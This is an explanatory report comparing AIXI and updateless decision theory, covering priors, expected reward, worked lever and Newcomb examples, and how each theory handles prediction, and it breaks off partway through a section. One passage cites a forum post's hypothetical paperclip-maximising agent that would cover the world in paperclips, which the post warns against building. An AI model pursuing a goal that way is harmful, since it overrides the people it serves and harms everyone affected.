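# Updateless decision theory and AIXI: what each assumes about prediction and learning

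## AIXI and updateless decision theory in outline

AIXI and updateless decision theory (UDT) are two mathematical accounts of how an ideal agent would choose its actions. Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, introduced AIXI in 2000 in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. AIXI is an ideal learner that begins with no knowledge of its surroundings and has to find out by trial how to earn reward. Wei Dai set out UDT in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on LessWrong, a web forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. UDT is a rule for what a program should output when the world may contain other copies of that program, or a predictor that has already worked out what it will do.

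AIXI and updateless decision theory answer different questions, and a valid objection to one may not apply to the other. Readers may confuse them because both can be written as a weighted sum over computer programs.

### Terms the two theories share

An *agent* is anything that takes in information and picks *actions*. In Hutter's setting, the agent and its environment take turns, with the agent acting and the environment responding. *Reinforcement Learning via AIXI Approximation* (2010) calls each response a *percept*, which consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a numerical *reward*. Rewards can be very sparse. For chess, Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, suggests +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment.

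*Utility* is broader than reward because it scores how things turn out whether or not the agent sees the result. For example, a person's utility function can count what happens after their death to a grandchild they left money to, which a reward that arrives through the senses cannot do. AIXI uses reward and UDT uses utility. Either kind of agent is unsure what will follow from its choice, so it compares *expected* values. For each option, it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then prefers the option with the highest total.

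A *policy* specifies what the agent would do for everything it might observe. Suppose you hear a forecast each morning, either "rain" or "dry", and then decide whether to take an umbrella. There are four policies: always take it, never take it, take it only on "rain", and take it only on "dry". The last counts because a policy need not be sensible. AIXI's policies are much larger because their input is the entire history of actions and percepts so far.

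Suppose a box holds two coins, one ordinary and one with heads on both sides, and you draw one without looking. Before any toss, each coin has probability 1/2. These starting probabilities are the *prior*. You toss the coin and get heads. The two-headed coin was certain to give that result and the ordinary coin had only an even chance, so the two-headed coin is now twice as likely as the other, 2/3 against 1/3. A second head makes it 4/5 against 1/5. A tail at any point would permanently reduce the two-headed coin's probability to zero. Replacing the old probabilities with the new ones is *updating*. AIXI updates at every step, while UDT leaves this step out, hence its name. An updateless agent can still respond to what it sees, because it can adopt a policy such as "bet on heads after two heads in a row" without ever revising its prior.

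The hypotheses about a coin are obvious, but an agent in a completely unknown world has no such list. Programs serve as its hypotheses instead. A *program* is a finite set of instructions that we can write as a string of bits, so every program has a length. A function is *computable* if some program gives the right value for every input and then stops. Some functions are not computable. The standard example is the halting problem of determining whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever. No single program can do this for all programs.

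In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed treating programs as hypotheses. His *universal prior* gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a program ten bits longer than another gets 1/1024 of its weight. A long program's starting weight is tiny but never zero. Hutter credits the scheme to Ockham's preference for simple explanations and Epicurus's refusal to throw out any explanation that still fits the evidence.

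The universal prior has two problems. First, a program's length depends on the programming language, so people using different languages will assign different weights. Theorists often disregard the choice of language in the limit because an interpreter of fixed length can translate one language into another, but Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) warn in *From AGI to ASI* that it may matter in practice. Second, nobody can calculate the prior exactly. Finding the total weight behind a given string of data would require knowing which programs ever produce it, and the halting problem makes this impossible to determine in general.

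### What AIXI is for

By 2000, decision theory explained how to act under uncertainty if you already know the true probabilities of what the environment will do. Solomonoff had shown how to predict a sequence of data without knowing the true probabilities, but only when the predictions don't affect what comes next. Hutter combined the two in AIXI, which replaces the true probabilities with a version of Solomonoff's universal prior that covers environments that react to the agent, and then plans for the highest expected reward.

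AIXI starts without knowing its task or its environment. In chess, for example, it isn't told the rules or even that it is playing chess. It has to infer both from its percepts, which include an occasional reward of +1 or −1. Hutter's later introduction, *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, states only one assumption about the environment, that it comes from a computable distribution.

Genewein and colleagues, including Hutter, explain that AIXI gets the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with each weighted by the universal prior. This advantage depends on the prior, and AIXI may still lose to a specialist in any particular environment. An ordinary chess program would presumably beat AIXI in AIXI's first game, because AIXI would still be working out what the pieces do.

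Nobody can run AIXI, which the original paper listed as the theory's major drawback. Hutter later described it as more a formal definition than an algorithm, but thought that a program could approximate its actions in the limit, making successive guesses that eventually settle on the right one. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that no program can do this for AIXI itself, though one can for a variant that falls short of the best expected reward by a small margin. AIXI still offers a fixed point of reference, and Genewein and colleagues use it as the upper end of a scale of machine intelligence for measuring real systems.

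### What UDT is for

Dai begins the post by asking readers to imagine being a decision algorithm that has its own source code, S, and a string of bits, X, containing all its memories and sense data. The algorithm must choose what to output.

To compare two possible outputs, Y and Z, Dai asks what would follow from the mathematical fact that S returns Y on input X. Any program that calls S with that input will receive Y, and so will any program that instead calls a differently written routine that gives the same outputs as S in every case. If we view the physical universe as a very large program with S running somewhere inside it, the choice of output has effects wherever the universe runs S, or something equivalent, on X. This may be in more than one place.

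You have no reason to think this way in most everyday decisions. Dai was responding to a set of related puzzles in which following the usual theories of rational choice seemed to lead to bad decisions. Two of these puzzles come up throughout this report.

In Newcomb's problem, a predictor with an excellent record sets out two boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. After the predictor has made its forecast and closed the boxes, you choose whether to take one or both.

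In the twin prisoner's dilemma, two copies of one program, with identical memories, run on separate machines, and each must cooperate or defect. Each copy earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. The question is whether a copy should reason as though its choice also determines the other's.

*Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, traces both puzzles to the fact that real agents are part of the world and smaller than it. The world therefore has room for another copy of the agent, or for something similar enough to predict its behaviour. The survey's main example of an agent outside its world is AIXI, which Demski and Garrabrant compare to someone playing a video game. The player sends in button presses, gets pictures back, and never has to consider whether the game contains a copy of the player.

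Several people contributed to UDT. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on the forum, had been working on a "timeless" decision theory without publishing the details, and Dai wrote the post partly because they seemed unlikely to appear soon. In the comments, Dai credited Vladimir Nesov with the idea of dropping the update. Nesov had also invented counterfactual mugging, the coin-toss problem that shows most clearly what dropping the update achieves. Gary Drescher pointed out in the same thread that his book *Good and Real* contains a similar case. Dai recalled posting something close to the idea on a mailing list in 2001, and thinking then that probably nobody would manage to practise it even if it worked.

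Dai acknowledges two gaps in UDT. First, an agent that reasons about the outputs of programs needs degrees of belief about mathematical facts it has not proved, and nobody had a satisfactory account of those beliefs. Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" that supplies them. Second, UDT needs a way to translate what someone wants from the physical universe into preferences about programs. AIXI's definition, by contrast, is complete except for how to break ties, once the programming language, the possible actions and percepts, and the agent's lifespan are fixed.

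### Why people confuse them

The two theories do resemble each other in some ways. Both describe agents that maximise an expected value and that nobody could build as specified, and both treat possible worlds as programs. Dai's post doesn't specify how to weight those programs, but weighting them by simplicity is a natural choice. *Pitfalls of Building UDT Agents*, a forum post by a researcher who works on AIXI-like agents, describes something like Solomonoff's prior as part of the standard picture of UDT.

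AIXI and UDT can look even more alike on paper. *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) presents AIXI in a form that amounts to a grid. Each row is a policy, each column is a computable environment, and each cell contains the total reward that the policy earns in that environment. AIXI multiplies each column by the probability of its environment, sums each row, and picks the policy with the highest sum. UDT fits the same grid, with world programs as the columns and utilities in the cells.

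AIXI and UDT differ in how they evaluate a policy in a given environment. In AIXI, the policy interacts with the environment one step at a time, and the environment responds to the actions it has received. In UDT, the environment is a program that already contains the agent's algorithm, perhaps in several places and perhaps inside a predictor, and evaluating a policy means working out how the whole program would run if the algorithm followed it. The two formulas can therefore give different values for the same policy, even though they have the same outline.

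The recorded mix-ups are exchanges on discussion forums, which are weak evidence that specialists often make the mistake. In one, a commenter considers a hybrid of the two theories and asks how an uncomputable agent could find itself inside a computable universe. This is a difficulty for AIXI if you take it as a description of a physical machine. Whether it is also a difficulty for UDT depends on the version of UDT, and the table shows why.

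| | AIXI | UDT |
|---|---|---|
| What a hypothesis is | An environment: a rule that takes in the agent's actions and gives the probability of each percept | A world program: a whole possible world, with the agent's algorithm included |
| Where the agent sits | Outside the environment, connected to it by actions and percepts | Inside the world program, possibly in several places |
| What the agent chooses | The next action, by expected future reward given the history so far | A whole policy, by expected utility under the prior |
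| What observations do | Change the weights of the environments, and rule some out | Select which part of the policy applies; the prior weights stay as they were |
| What is uncomputable | The agent itself; by Leike and Hutter's result, no program can even approximate it in the limit | It depends on the world programs, their weights and the mathematical intuition. A universal prior over all programs brings uncomputability in; a short list of simple programs need not |

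Dai's three examples of updateless decision theory vary widely in difficulty. Two of them, counterfactual mugging and a game of predicting the colours of balls drawn from an urn, are short Python programs that a patient reader can follow. In the third, the agent has preferences over all mathematical structures, and Dai says that handling this case would require solving the theory's open problems in their most general form.

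The row on what the agent chooses simplifies both theories. The grid describes AIXI as choosing a policy too, which for AIXI is equivalent to choosing one action at a time, because a plan that is best at the outset remains best as the percepts come in. In Dai's first version of UDT, from 2009, the agent picked one output for the one input it had received. A correction a few months later had it choose a whole policy instead.

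## How AIXI learns about its environment and picks actions

AIXI interacts with its environment in numbered cycles. In each cycle it sends an action, receives a percept, revises the weights of its hypotheses and uses the new weights to plan its next action. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* models this exchange as two computers that share two tapes. The agent writes its action on one tape, the environment reads it and writes a percept on the other, and the agent reads the percept before the next cycle begins. Each machine also has a work tape that the other cannot read, so only actions and percepts pass between them.

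The agent and the environment are both machines that read and write strings. The agent differs from the environment because it has to collect as much reward as it can. The environment may also learn from the agent's actions, but the setup doesn't require it to.

### The AIXI equation

Hutter fits AIXI into one line. Suppose AIXI lives for *m* cycles and has reached cycle *k*. It then takes the action

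$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[\,r_k+\cdots+r_m\,]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *q* | A program that serves as one hypothesis about the environment |
| ℓ(*q*) | The length of that program in bits. Two to the power −ℓ(*q*) is its weight in the universal prior |
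| *U* | A universal computer, which can run any program. *U*(*q*, a₁…aₘ) is the string of percepts that *q* produces when it receives the actions a₁ to aₘ |
| oₜ, rₜ | The observation and the reward in cycle *t* |
| rₖ + … + rₘ | The total reward from the current cycle to the last |
| Σ | A sum over every possible percept or, at the far right, over every program that fits |
| max | The value of the best action in that cycle |
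| arg max | The best action itself |

The bracket omits past rewards because no action can change them now. Past percepts still matter because the last sum includes only programs that would have produced every percept AIXI has received, given the actions it took. AIXI learns by permanently eliminating any program that gets a percept wrong.

For example, suppose that only three programs exist, and that AIXI can press a red or a green button for a reward of 1 or 0. A 10-bit program gives a reward of 1 for either button, a 12-bit program gives it only for red, and a 13-bit program gives it only for green. Their weights are in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1. AIXI presses red and receives 1, which eliminates the 13-bit program. The other two programs fit the evidence equally well, but the shorter one still has four times the weight of the longer one, so AIXI now assigns a probability of 0.8 to receiving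 1 if it presses green.

The maxima and sums alternate because actions and percepts do. AIXI starts at the end of its life and finds the best last action for every history that could lead up to it. It then averages over the percept just before that action, picks the best action one cycle earlier, and works back to the present. This is called an expectimax search. A chess program searches similarly, but it assumes the opponent's best reply where AIXI takes an average. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* points out that an agent that maximised only its next reward, instead of looking all the way ahead, would play chess very badly because almost every move earns nothing.

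The same work treats how far ahead AIXI looks as the only significant arbitrary choice in the model. That now seems optimistic, since *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that some choices of *U* can stop AIXI from exploring. Many later papers give the agent an endless life and make distant rewards count for less. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) multiplies a reward by a factor γ for each cycle of delay. If γ is 0.99, the next 459 cycles carry 99% of the total weight, so an agent loses very little by planning only that far ahead.

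### Environments as probabilities of percepts

Each program in the equation is deterministic, so the same actions always lead to the same percepts. No single program matches a lever that pays 80% of the time. But a large collection of programs can represent the lever if each has its own fixed list of wins and losses, and the programs that pay on any given pull hold 80% of the weight.

*A Monte Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009) gives an equivalent form of AIXI that handles chance directly. Each hypothesis is now an environment, ν (the Greek letter nu), which gives probabilities to percepts. AIXI combines the environments into a *mixture*, ξ (xi):

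$$\xi(e_1\ldots e_t \,\|\, a_1\ldots a_t)=\sum_{\nu} w(\nu)\;\nu(e_1\ldots e_t \,\|\, a_1\ldots a_t)$$

Here eₜ is the percept in cycle *t*, and ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ) is the probability that environment ν returns percepts e₁ to eₜ if the agent takes actions a₁ to aₜ. The prior weight w(ν) comes from applying the universal prior to the shortest description of ν. Replacing the sum over programs in the first equation with ξ gives AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter (2025) state in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* that the program and environment versions of the mixture are equal up to a constant factor.

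After each percept AIXI revises the weights by Bayes's rule, which *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such agents, writes as

$$w(\nu \mid e) = \frac{w(\nu)\,\nu(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

As with the two coins earlier, an environment gains weight if it gave the percept a higher probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one. If it gave the percept a probability of zero, its weight falls to zero.

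#### Chronological semimeasures

The environments in the mixture are *chronological semimeasures*. "Chronological" means that a percept may depend on earlier percepts and on actions the agent has already taken, but not on later actions. If two sequences of actions agree for ten cycles and then differ, a chronological environment must give the first ten percepts the same probabilities under both. The two-tape model meets this condition automatically, because the environment must write each percept before it can read the next action.

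A semimeasure is like an ordinary probability distribution, except that the probabilities of the possible next percepts may sum to less than 1. The sum can fall short because a program can run forever without producing another percept, and ruling out all such programs in advance would require solving the halting problem. Leike and Hutter mention that the missing probability could be interpreted as the chance that the environment ends or the agent dies, but they consider it mainly a technical trick, and their results don't depend on the interpretation.

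AIXI's mixture includes every chronological semimeasure that a program can approximate from below, using estimates that only rise towards the true value. These semimeasures include all computable environments.

#### Why actions have their own channel

The double bar in ν(e ‖ a) separates percepts, which have probabilities, from actions, which are inputs. Leike and Hutter stress in their paper on computability that an environment is therefore not a joint probability distribution over actions and percepts. Wyeth (2025) writes in *Unbounded Embedded Agency* that AIXI "does not predict its own decisions, it plans them".

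As a result, AIXI never treats its own action as evidence about which environment it is in. Its weights on environments change only when a percept arrives. If an agent's hypotheses also included how likely it was to pull a lever, pulling it would favour the hypotheses that had given the pull a higher probability, before the agent saw whether it brought a reward. Kim and Lee write the probability of a whole history as the product of the policy's probabilities for the actions and the environment's probabilities for the percepts. The policy's part is the same whichever environment is true, so it cancels when AIXI compares environments.

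This arrangement suits an agent choosing an action, because the agent needs a forecast for every option, including those it will reject. It also means that AIXI's hypotheses do not need to include AIXI itself. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its mixture, which causes problems for variants that predict their own actions.

The separate channel also has a drawback. Wyeth describes an example, suggested by Samuel Alexander, of a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. In some rooms, radiation flips bits in the robot's computer and makes it misbehave. AIXI assumes that the action it chooses is the action that happens, so it would never learn how the radiation affects its decisions. It would keep returning to those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

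### An example with two levers

Suppose AIXI runs for two cycles and pulls one of two levers, A or B, in each. Each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The mixture contains only two environments, each with a prior weight of one half. Lever A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.8 in environment 1 and 0.2 in environment 2. Lever B does so with probability 0.5 in both. Statisticians call this a bandit problem.

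On the first pull, lever A gives a reward with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as lever B, so an agent that looked only one step ahead would have no reason to prefer either. AIXI also considers what it will know before the second pull.

| What AIXI has seen | Weight of environment 1 | Weight of environment 2 | Chance that A pays next | Chance that B pays next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
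| Nothing yet | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A paid | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| A did not pay | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| B paid or did not pay | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If A pays, Bayes's rule gives environment 1 a new weight of 0.5 × 0.8 / 0.5 = 0.8. The chance that A pays again is then 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, so AIXI stays with A. If A doesn't pay, the two weights swap, A's chance falls to 0.32, and AIXI switches to B. Each result has probability 0.5, so trying A first is worth

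0.5 + 0.5 × 0.68 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.09.

AIXI learns nothing from pulling B first, because B has the same chance of reward in both environments. The weights stay at one half, the second pull has an expected reward of 0.5 whichever lever AIXI chooses, and the expected total is 1.00. AIXI therefore pulls A first.

The extra 0.09 is the value of the information, and it comes entirely from the second pull, which AIXI can choose differently depending on the result of the first. If AIXI had to choose both pulls in advance, all four possible sequences would be worth exactly 1.00. This is why the equation needs a sum over percepts between one maximum and the next. An agent that knew from the start which environment it was in would do better still, expecting 1.6 in environment 1 and 1.0 in environment 2, or 1.3 on average.

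AIXI explores only when it expects more reward from doing so. Suppose B pays with probability 0.6 instead of 0.5. Trying A first is worth 1.14 and pulling B twice is worth 1.20, so AIXI never tries A. With four pulls, AIXI has more time to use what it learns. Trying A first is now worth about 2.45, against 2.40 for B first, so AIXI tries A. It may also stop exploring later. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) gives a small example in which an agent of this kind has to explore early, but would do worse by exploring after a long run without success.

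### What AIXI is certain to learn

If the true environment μ (mu) is in the mixture, its prior weight w(μ) is above zero, and the mixture always gives a run of percepts at least w(μ) times the probability that μ gives it. In the two-lever example, μ can never give a run of payouts more than twice the probability that the mixture gives it, however long the run. If AIXI's forecasts stayed wrong by a fixed amount, the ratio of μ's probability to the mixture's would multiply with every percept until it exceeded this limit.

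Solomonoff turned this into a precise bound for predicting a string of bits. If the gap between the forecast and the true probability is squared at each step, the expected sum of these squares over all time is at most about 0.35 times the number of bits needed to describe the true distribution, plus a constant. For a distribution that takes 100 bits to describe, that is about 35. Because the sum is finite even over endless steps, the gaps must shrink towards zero. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* extends the argument to an agent that acts, and calls the actions "pure spectators" in the proof. The forecast and the true probability both take the same actions as given, so the same argument applies.

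This can happen quickly in the lever example. Each time A pays, the odds in favour of environment 1 are multiplied by 4, and each time it fails they are divided by 4. After ten pulls of A with eight payouts, the odds are 4,096 to 1 in favour of environment 1.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a thesis on AIXI and related agents, gives the corresponding result for rewards. If an agent follows some policy, the mixture's estimate of that policy's future reward converges to the true value with probability 1. This *on-policy* convergence applies to AIXI's own policy, so AIXI eventually predicts correctly how much reward it will get by continuing to follow that policy.

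The result doesn't cover actions that AIXI never tries. An agent might pull B a million times in a world where B gives a reward with probability 0.5 and A with probability 0.8. B has the same reward probability in both environments, so the agent's forecasts for B are correct throughout, as the theorem guarantees. Yet its weights on the two environments remain equal, and it never learns that A would give a reward more often. According to the thesis, an agent may wrongly believe that another policy is worse than its own, so it avoids that policy and never finds out that it is better.

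For AIXI's actions to match those of an agent that knows the true environment, its forecasts would also have to converge for the actions it doesn't take. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defines a class of environments where this happens and notes that some relevant environments fall outside it. No learner could succeed in every environment. In one of the paper's examples, one first action leads to a reward of 1 in every cycle and the other to a reward of 0 in every cycle, and nothing beforehand indicates which is which. Whatever an agent does first, there is a possible environment in which it then receives 0 in every cycle. Hutter suggests that it would be fairer to count this as one wrong decision than as a lifetime of lost rewards, since the agent had too little information to choose correctly.

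Even on-policy convergence depends on the true environment being in the mixture. Leike and Hutter consider this a rather weak assumption because the mixture is so large. It always holds for computable environments, but it can fail when the environment contains a second AIXI, whose actions are harder to compute than anything in the mixture.

### AIXI as a single choice of policy

AIXI has so far chosen one action at a time, using the weights as they stand after the latest percept. One can also define it by a single choice made before the first cycle. Let π (pi) be a policy. Wyeth and Hutter define the best policy for an environment ν as the one that maximises

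$$V_\nu^\pi=\sum_{t=1}^{m}\ \sum_{a_1e_1\ldots a_te_t} r_t\;\,\pi(a_1\ldots a_t\,\|\,e_1\ldots e_{t-1})\;\,\nu(e_1\ldots e_t\,\|\,a_1\ldots a_t)$$

The inner sum runs over every possible history of *t* cycles. The π term is the probability that the policy takes the history's actions when it receives the history's percepts, and it is 1 or 0 if the policy never randomises. The ν term is the probability of the percepts given the actions. The product of the two terms is the probability of the whole history, and it multiplies the reward rₜ from the last cycle. AIXI is the policy with the highest total when the environment is the mixture ξ. The only weights in this formula are the prior weights inside ξ.

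One policy is to pull A first, then pull A again if it gave a reward and B if it did not. Its average total reward is 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1.54 in environment 1 and 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64 in environment 2. Each environment has a prior weight of one half, so the policy's expected reward is 1.09, the same figure that updating gave. Always pulling A earns 1.60 in environment 1 but only 0.40 in environment 2, for an average of 1.00.

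The two methods agree because the total can be split by branch. After a first pull of A, there is one branch in which A paid and one in which it did not. The policy's actions in one branch affect only the rewards in that branch, so the best policy does whatever is best in each. In the branch where A paid, environment 1 has a weight of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and environment 2 has a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. Updating divides both weights by their sum, 0.5, to give 0.8 and 0.2. Dividing both by the same number cannot change which lever has the higher expected reward.

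*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that, for AIXI in general, maximising expected reward with the updated weights is the same as maximising it with the prior, conditional on the history.

The definitions differ slightly in how they treat histories that the policy can't reach. If AIXI chooses its whole policy at the start, a policy that begins by pulling A could include a foolish instruction for what to do after pulling B, because this would not lower its expected reward. Choosing step by step requires a sensible action after B too.

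The agreement also requires the agent to value future rewards consistently over time. An agent that always looks ten cycles ahead maximises a different set of rewards in each cycle, so in cycle 2 it may abandon the plan it made in cycle 1. A fixed lifetime or a constant discount factor avoids this.

The argument depends most on the branches being independent of each other. The form of AIXI's environments guarantees this, because percepts in the branch where A paid can depend only on what has happened in that branch, not on what the policy would have done if A had not paid.

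## How updateless decision theory picks a policy

Dai started updateless decision theory from whole worlds and asked how each would run if the agent's algorithm gave one output or another. The theory does not rely on the guarantee that lets AIXI treat the branches of its future separately.

### World programs

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, whoever builds the algorithm S has to supply a list of world programs (P1, P2, P3 and so on) and a utility function that scores how those programs run. Dai describes the list as the programs that S cares about.

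A program's *execution history* is the record of everything it does from start to finish. If P1 simulates a town, its history includes the houses the agent never visits, so the utility function can take them into account. Dai writes E1 for a history of P1, E2 for a history of P2, and so on. The utility function assigns one number to the whole sequence ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩.

Scoring the row as a whole allows preferences in which the value of an outcome in one world depends on what happens in another. Suppose P1 and P2 each produce some bars of chocolate, and an agent values the product of the two amounts. It prefers four bars in each world (a product of 16) to nine in P1 and none in P2, or to none in P1 and nine in P2 (a product of 0 in either case). No pair of probabilities for the two worlds gives both preferences, because each probability would have to be below 4/9 and the two must add up to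 1.

Usually, though, what you want in one world has nothing to do with what happens in another. The utility function then splits into separate terms:

$$U(E_1,E_2,\ldots)=w_1\,u_1(E_1)+w_2\,u_2(E_2)+\cdots$$

Here u₁ scores a history of P1 on its own, and w₁ is the weight of P1. The weights add up to 1 and are UDT's prior. They are part of the utility function, which is odd by AIXI's standards.

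Writing such a function for the real world is hard. We don't know the true physics, and *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* (2011), a forum post, points out that if you were handed a program for some unfamiliar physics, you would struggle to find the people in the record of its run, or even something as simple as a paperclip. Toy problems avoid this difficulty because their world programs keep a running total of someone's money.

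### How an output has consequences

The twin prisoner's dilemma can be written as a short world program that calls S twice with input X and pays each copy according to the two answers. In this example, each copy gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets $5 and the other gets nothing.

If S returns "cooperate" on X, both calls return "cooperate" and each copy gets $3. If S returns "defect", each gets $1. Neither copy can get $5, because S would have to give two different answers to the same input. S should therefore cooperate, whether its utility function counts the total payout or only the first machine's payout.

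Dai uses the term *computational consequences* for effects that reach a program through its calls to S. *Logical consequences* are broader, because they also reach programs that run an equivalent routine, even if it is written differently. A routine might also be only partly linked to S, for example by returning only the first bit of S's output or by agreeing with S on only some inputs.

A predictor's link to S is usually partial too. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor might run a rough model of S, and S may be unable to prove how accurate the model is. Dai handles such cases with the mathematical intuition, which takes a possible output and returns probabilities for how the world programs would run. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.99 that the prediction matches S's output, whichever output that is. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both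 has an expected value of 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

If the "predictor" went by star signs instead, you could infer nothing about the prediction from S's output. The chance of finding the million would be the same whether S took one box or both, so S would do better by $1,000 if it took both. The recommendation to take one box therefore depends on the logical link between the prediction and S.

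Other correlations are harder to classify. The smoking lesion problem asks whether someone who enjoys smoking should give it up, given that smoking is harmless but a brain lesion makes people likely both to smoke and to get cancer. AlephNeil, in *What is Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010), argues that UDT recommends smoking. A lesion that makes people choose to smoke must already have determined part of their decision algorithm, whereas UDT selects an algorithm as if no part of it were already determined. One commenter who otherwise praised the post thought this looked like cheating. The complaint seems fair to me as far as it goes, since the argument removes the lesion's influence on the decision, which is what made the problem difficult.

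### Choosing one output at a time

The 2009 version of the theory, now known as UDT 1.0, works as follows. S receives X. For each output it could give, it asks the mathematical intuition how likely each row of execution histories would be. It multiplies those probabilities by the utilities, adds up the results, and returns the output with the highest total. In 2011 McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, put this into symbols:

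$$EU_X(Y)=\sum_{E} M(X,Y,E)\;U(E)$$

E is a list of execution histories, one for each world program, and U(E) is its utility. M is the mathematical intuition. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the world programs run exactly as E describes if S returns Y on input X. For any X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1 over all E.

Once S is fixed, a world program with no random element has only one true execution history. The sum covers several possible histories because nobody has run the program yet, so the probabilities in M represent uncertainty about mathematics. The weights in U are separate and represent how much the agent cares about each world. McAllister adds that M doesn't need the full code of the world programs, as long as it can produce probabilities.

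Dai was tentative about parts of this. He used an expected value over mathematical possibilities as a placeholder until somebody worked out the right way to handle them, and he chose the procedure of trying every output in turn only because it was the simplest to describe.

No step in the procedure revises the weights. Suppose P1 has a weight of 0.9, never calls S with input X, and doesn't depend in any other way on what S would do with X. It has a utility of 7 whatever S returns. P2 has a weight of 0.1 and does call S with X, with a utility of 10 if S returns Y and 4 if it returns Z. The totals are

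Y: 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 10 = 7.3

Z: 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × 4 = 6.7

An agent that updated on receiving X would rule out P1, raise the weight of P2 to 1, and compare 10 with 4. It would also choose Y. P1 adds 6.3 to both totals, so leaving it in doesn't change the choice. In Dai's urn example, too, the best outputs match the predictions of an agent that updates.

The two methods can disagree if P1 contains a predictor that predicts what S would do with X, as in counterfactual mugging. P1's utility then depends on S's output, but an agent that had ruled out P1 would not take this into account.

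### Where the weights come from

Dai's post gives no rule for choosing or weighting the world programs. The builder could list two programs and give each a weight of one half, which is enough for most of the standard puzzles, or list every program and use the universal prior. Either choice would produce a UDT agent, whereas an agent with a short, hand-picked list of environments would be similar to AIXI but would not be AIXI.

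It also isn't obvious what the weights mean. Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (December 2009) considers four possibilities. Perhaps only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one. Perhaps all possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one you are in. Perhaps some worlds are more real than others. Or perhaps all of them are real, and the weights measure how much you care about each.

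Dai's difficulty with all four readings was that the choice of prior is arbitrary. A prior should describe a state of total ignorance, but any particular prior contains some information. In the universal prior, this includes the choice of programming language, and it is hard to say where someone who had observed nothing would get it. Dai leaned towards the fourth reading because people are allowed to have arbitrary values.

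In UDT, only the product of a weight and a utility affects the choice, so caring and belief cannot be separated mathematically. Suppose one agent gives two worlds weights of 0.2 and 0.8, and values a rescue at 30 in the first and 10 in the second. Another gives both worlds a weight of 0.5 and values the rescue at 12 in the first and 16 in the second. Both agents get products of 6 and 8, so they will always make the same decisions about rescues.

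In the discussion below the post, a reader asked why anyone who accepted this view wouldn't give all the weight to worlds where everything happens to go well. The reply was that people don't in fact care only about such worlds. Even with proof that all possible worlds were real, you probably wouldn't put your savings into lottery tickets. But this only describes the preferences people already have. It doesn't show that different weights would be a mistake, and Dai conceded that the caring view might just add another hard problem to those already grouped under "values".

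A universal prior is attractive because it gives every computable world some weight. David Matolcsi argues in *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026) that this may not help much with decisions, because the weights depend on the choice of programming language. In some contrived language, the laws of physics plus Bigfoot standing in the next room make a very short program. Unlimited evidence would eventually outweigh the choice of language, but you have to decide whether to open the door before then. Matolcsi also questions limiting the prior to computable worlds. An agent with such a prior would have to assign zero probability to a trustworthy alien civilisation's claim that it had a device for solving the halting problem.

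UDT doesn't need that restriction. Dai wrote the theory in terms of programs for simplicity, but allowed a world to be any mathematical object with S embedded in it. *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012) includes the question of how to avoid assuming that we live in a computable universe.

The universal prior can appear in a UDT agent's goal instead of its weights. *A way of specifying utility functions for UDT* suggests asking the agent to make a string of bits that describes a paperclip as probable as possible under the universal prior. The prior is a sum over all programs, including programs that contain the agent, so the agent's output logically affects the prior. Nobody would need to know the true physics. The post says such an agent would probably cover the world in paperclips, and it warns readers not to build one, even with a kinder goal. A commenter doubted that the method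 would pick out the right thing, because a string stored in a physical memory looks nothing like the string itself, and the instructions for finding it might be longer than a description of the universe.

### Two copies with different labels

In February 2010, Dai described a game that UDT 1.0 seems to get wrong. A predictor called Omega copies you and gives each copy a number, 1 or 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses option A or B without communicating with the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same option.

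People find this easy. Many would pair 1 with A and 2 with B, and trust the other copy to do the same. It is harder to reach this answer with UDT 1.0, which considers only the output for the input it has received.

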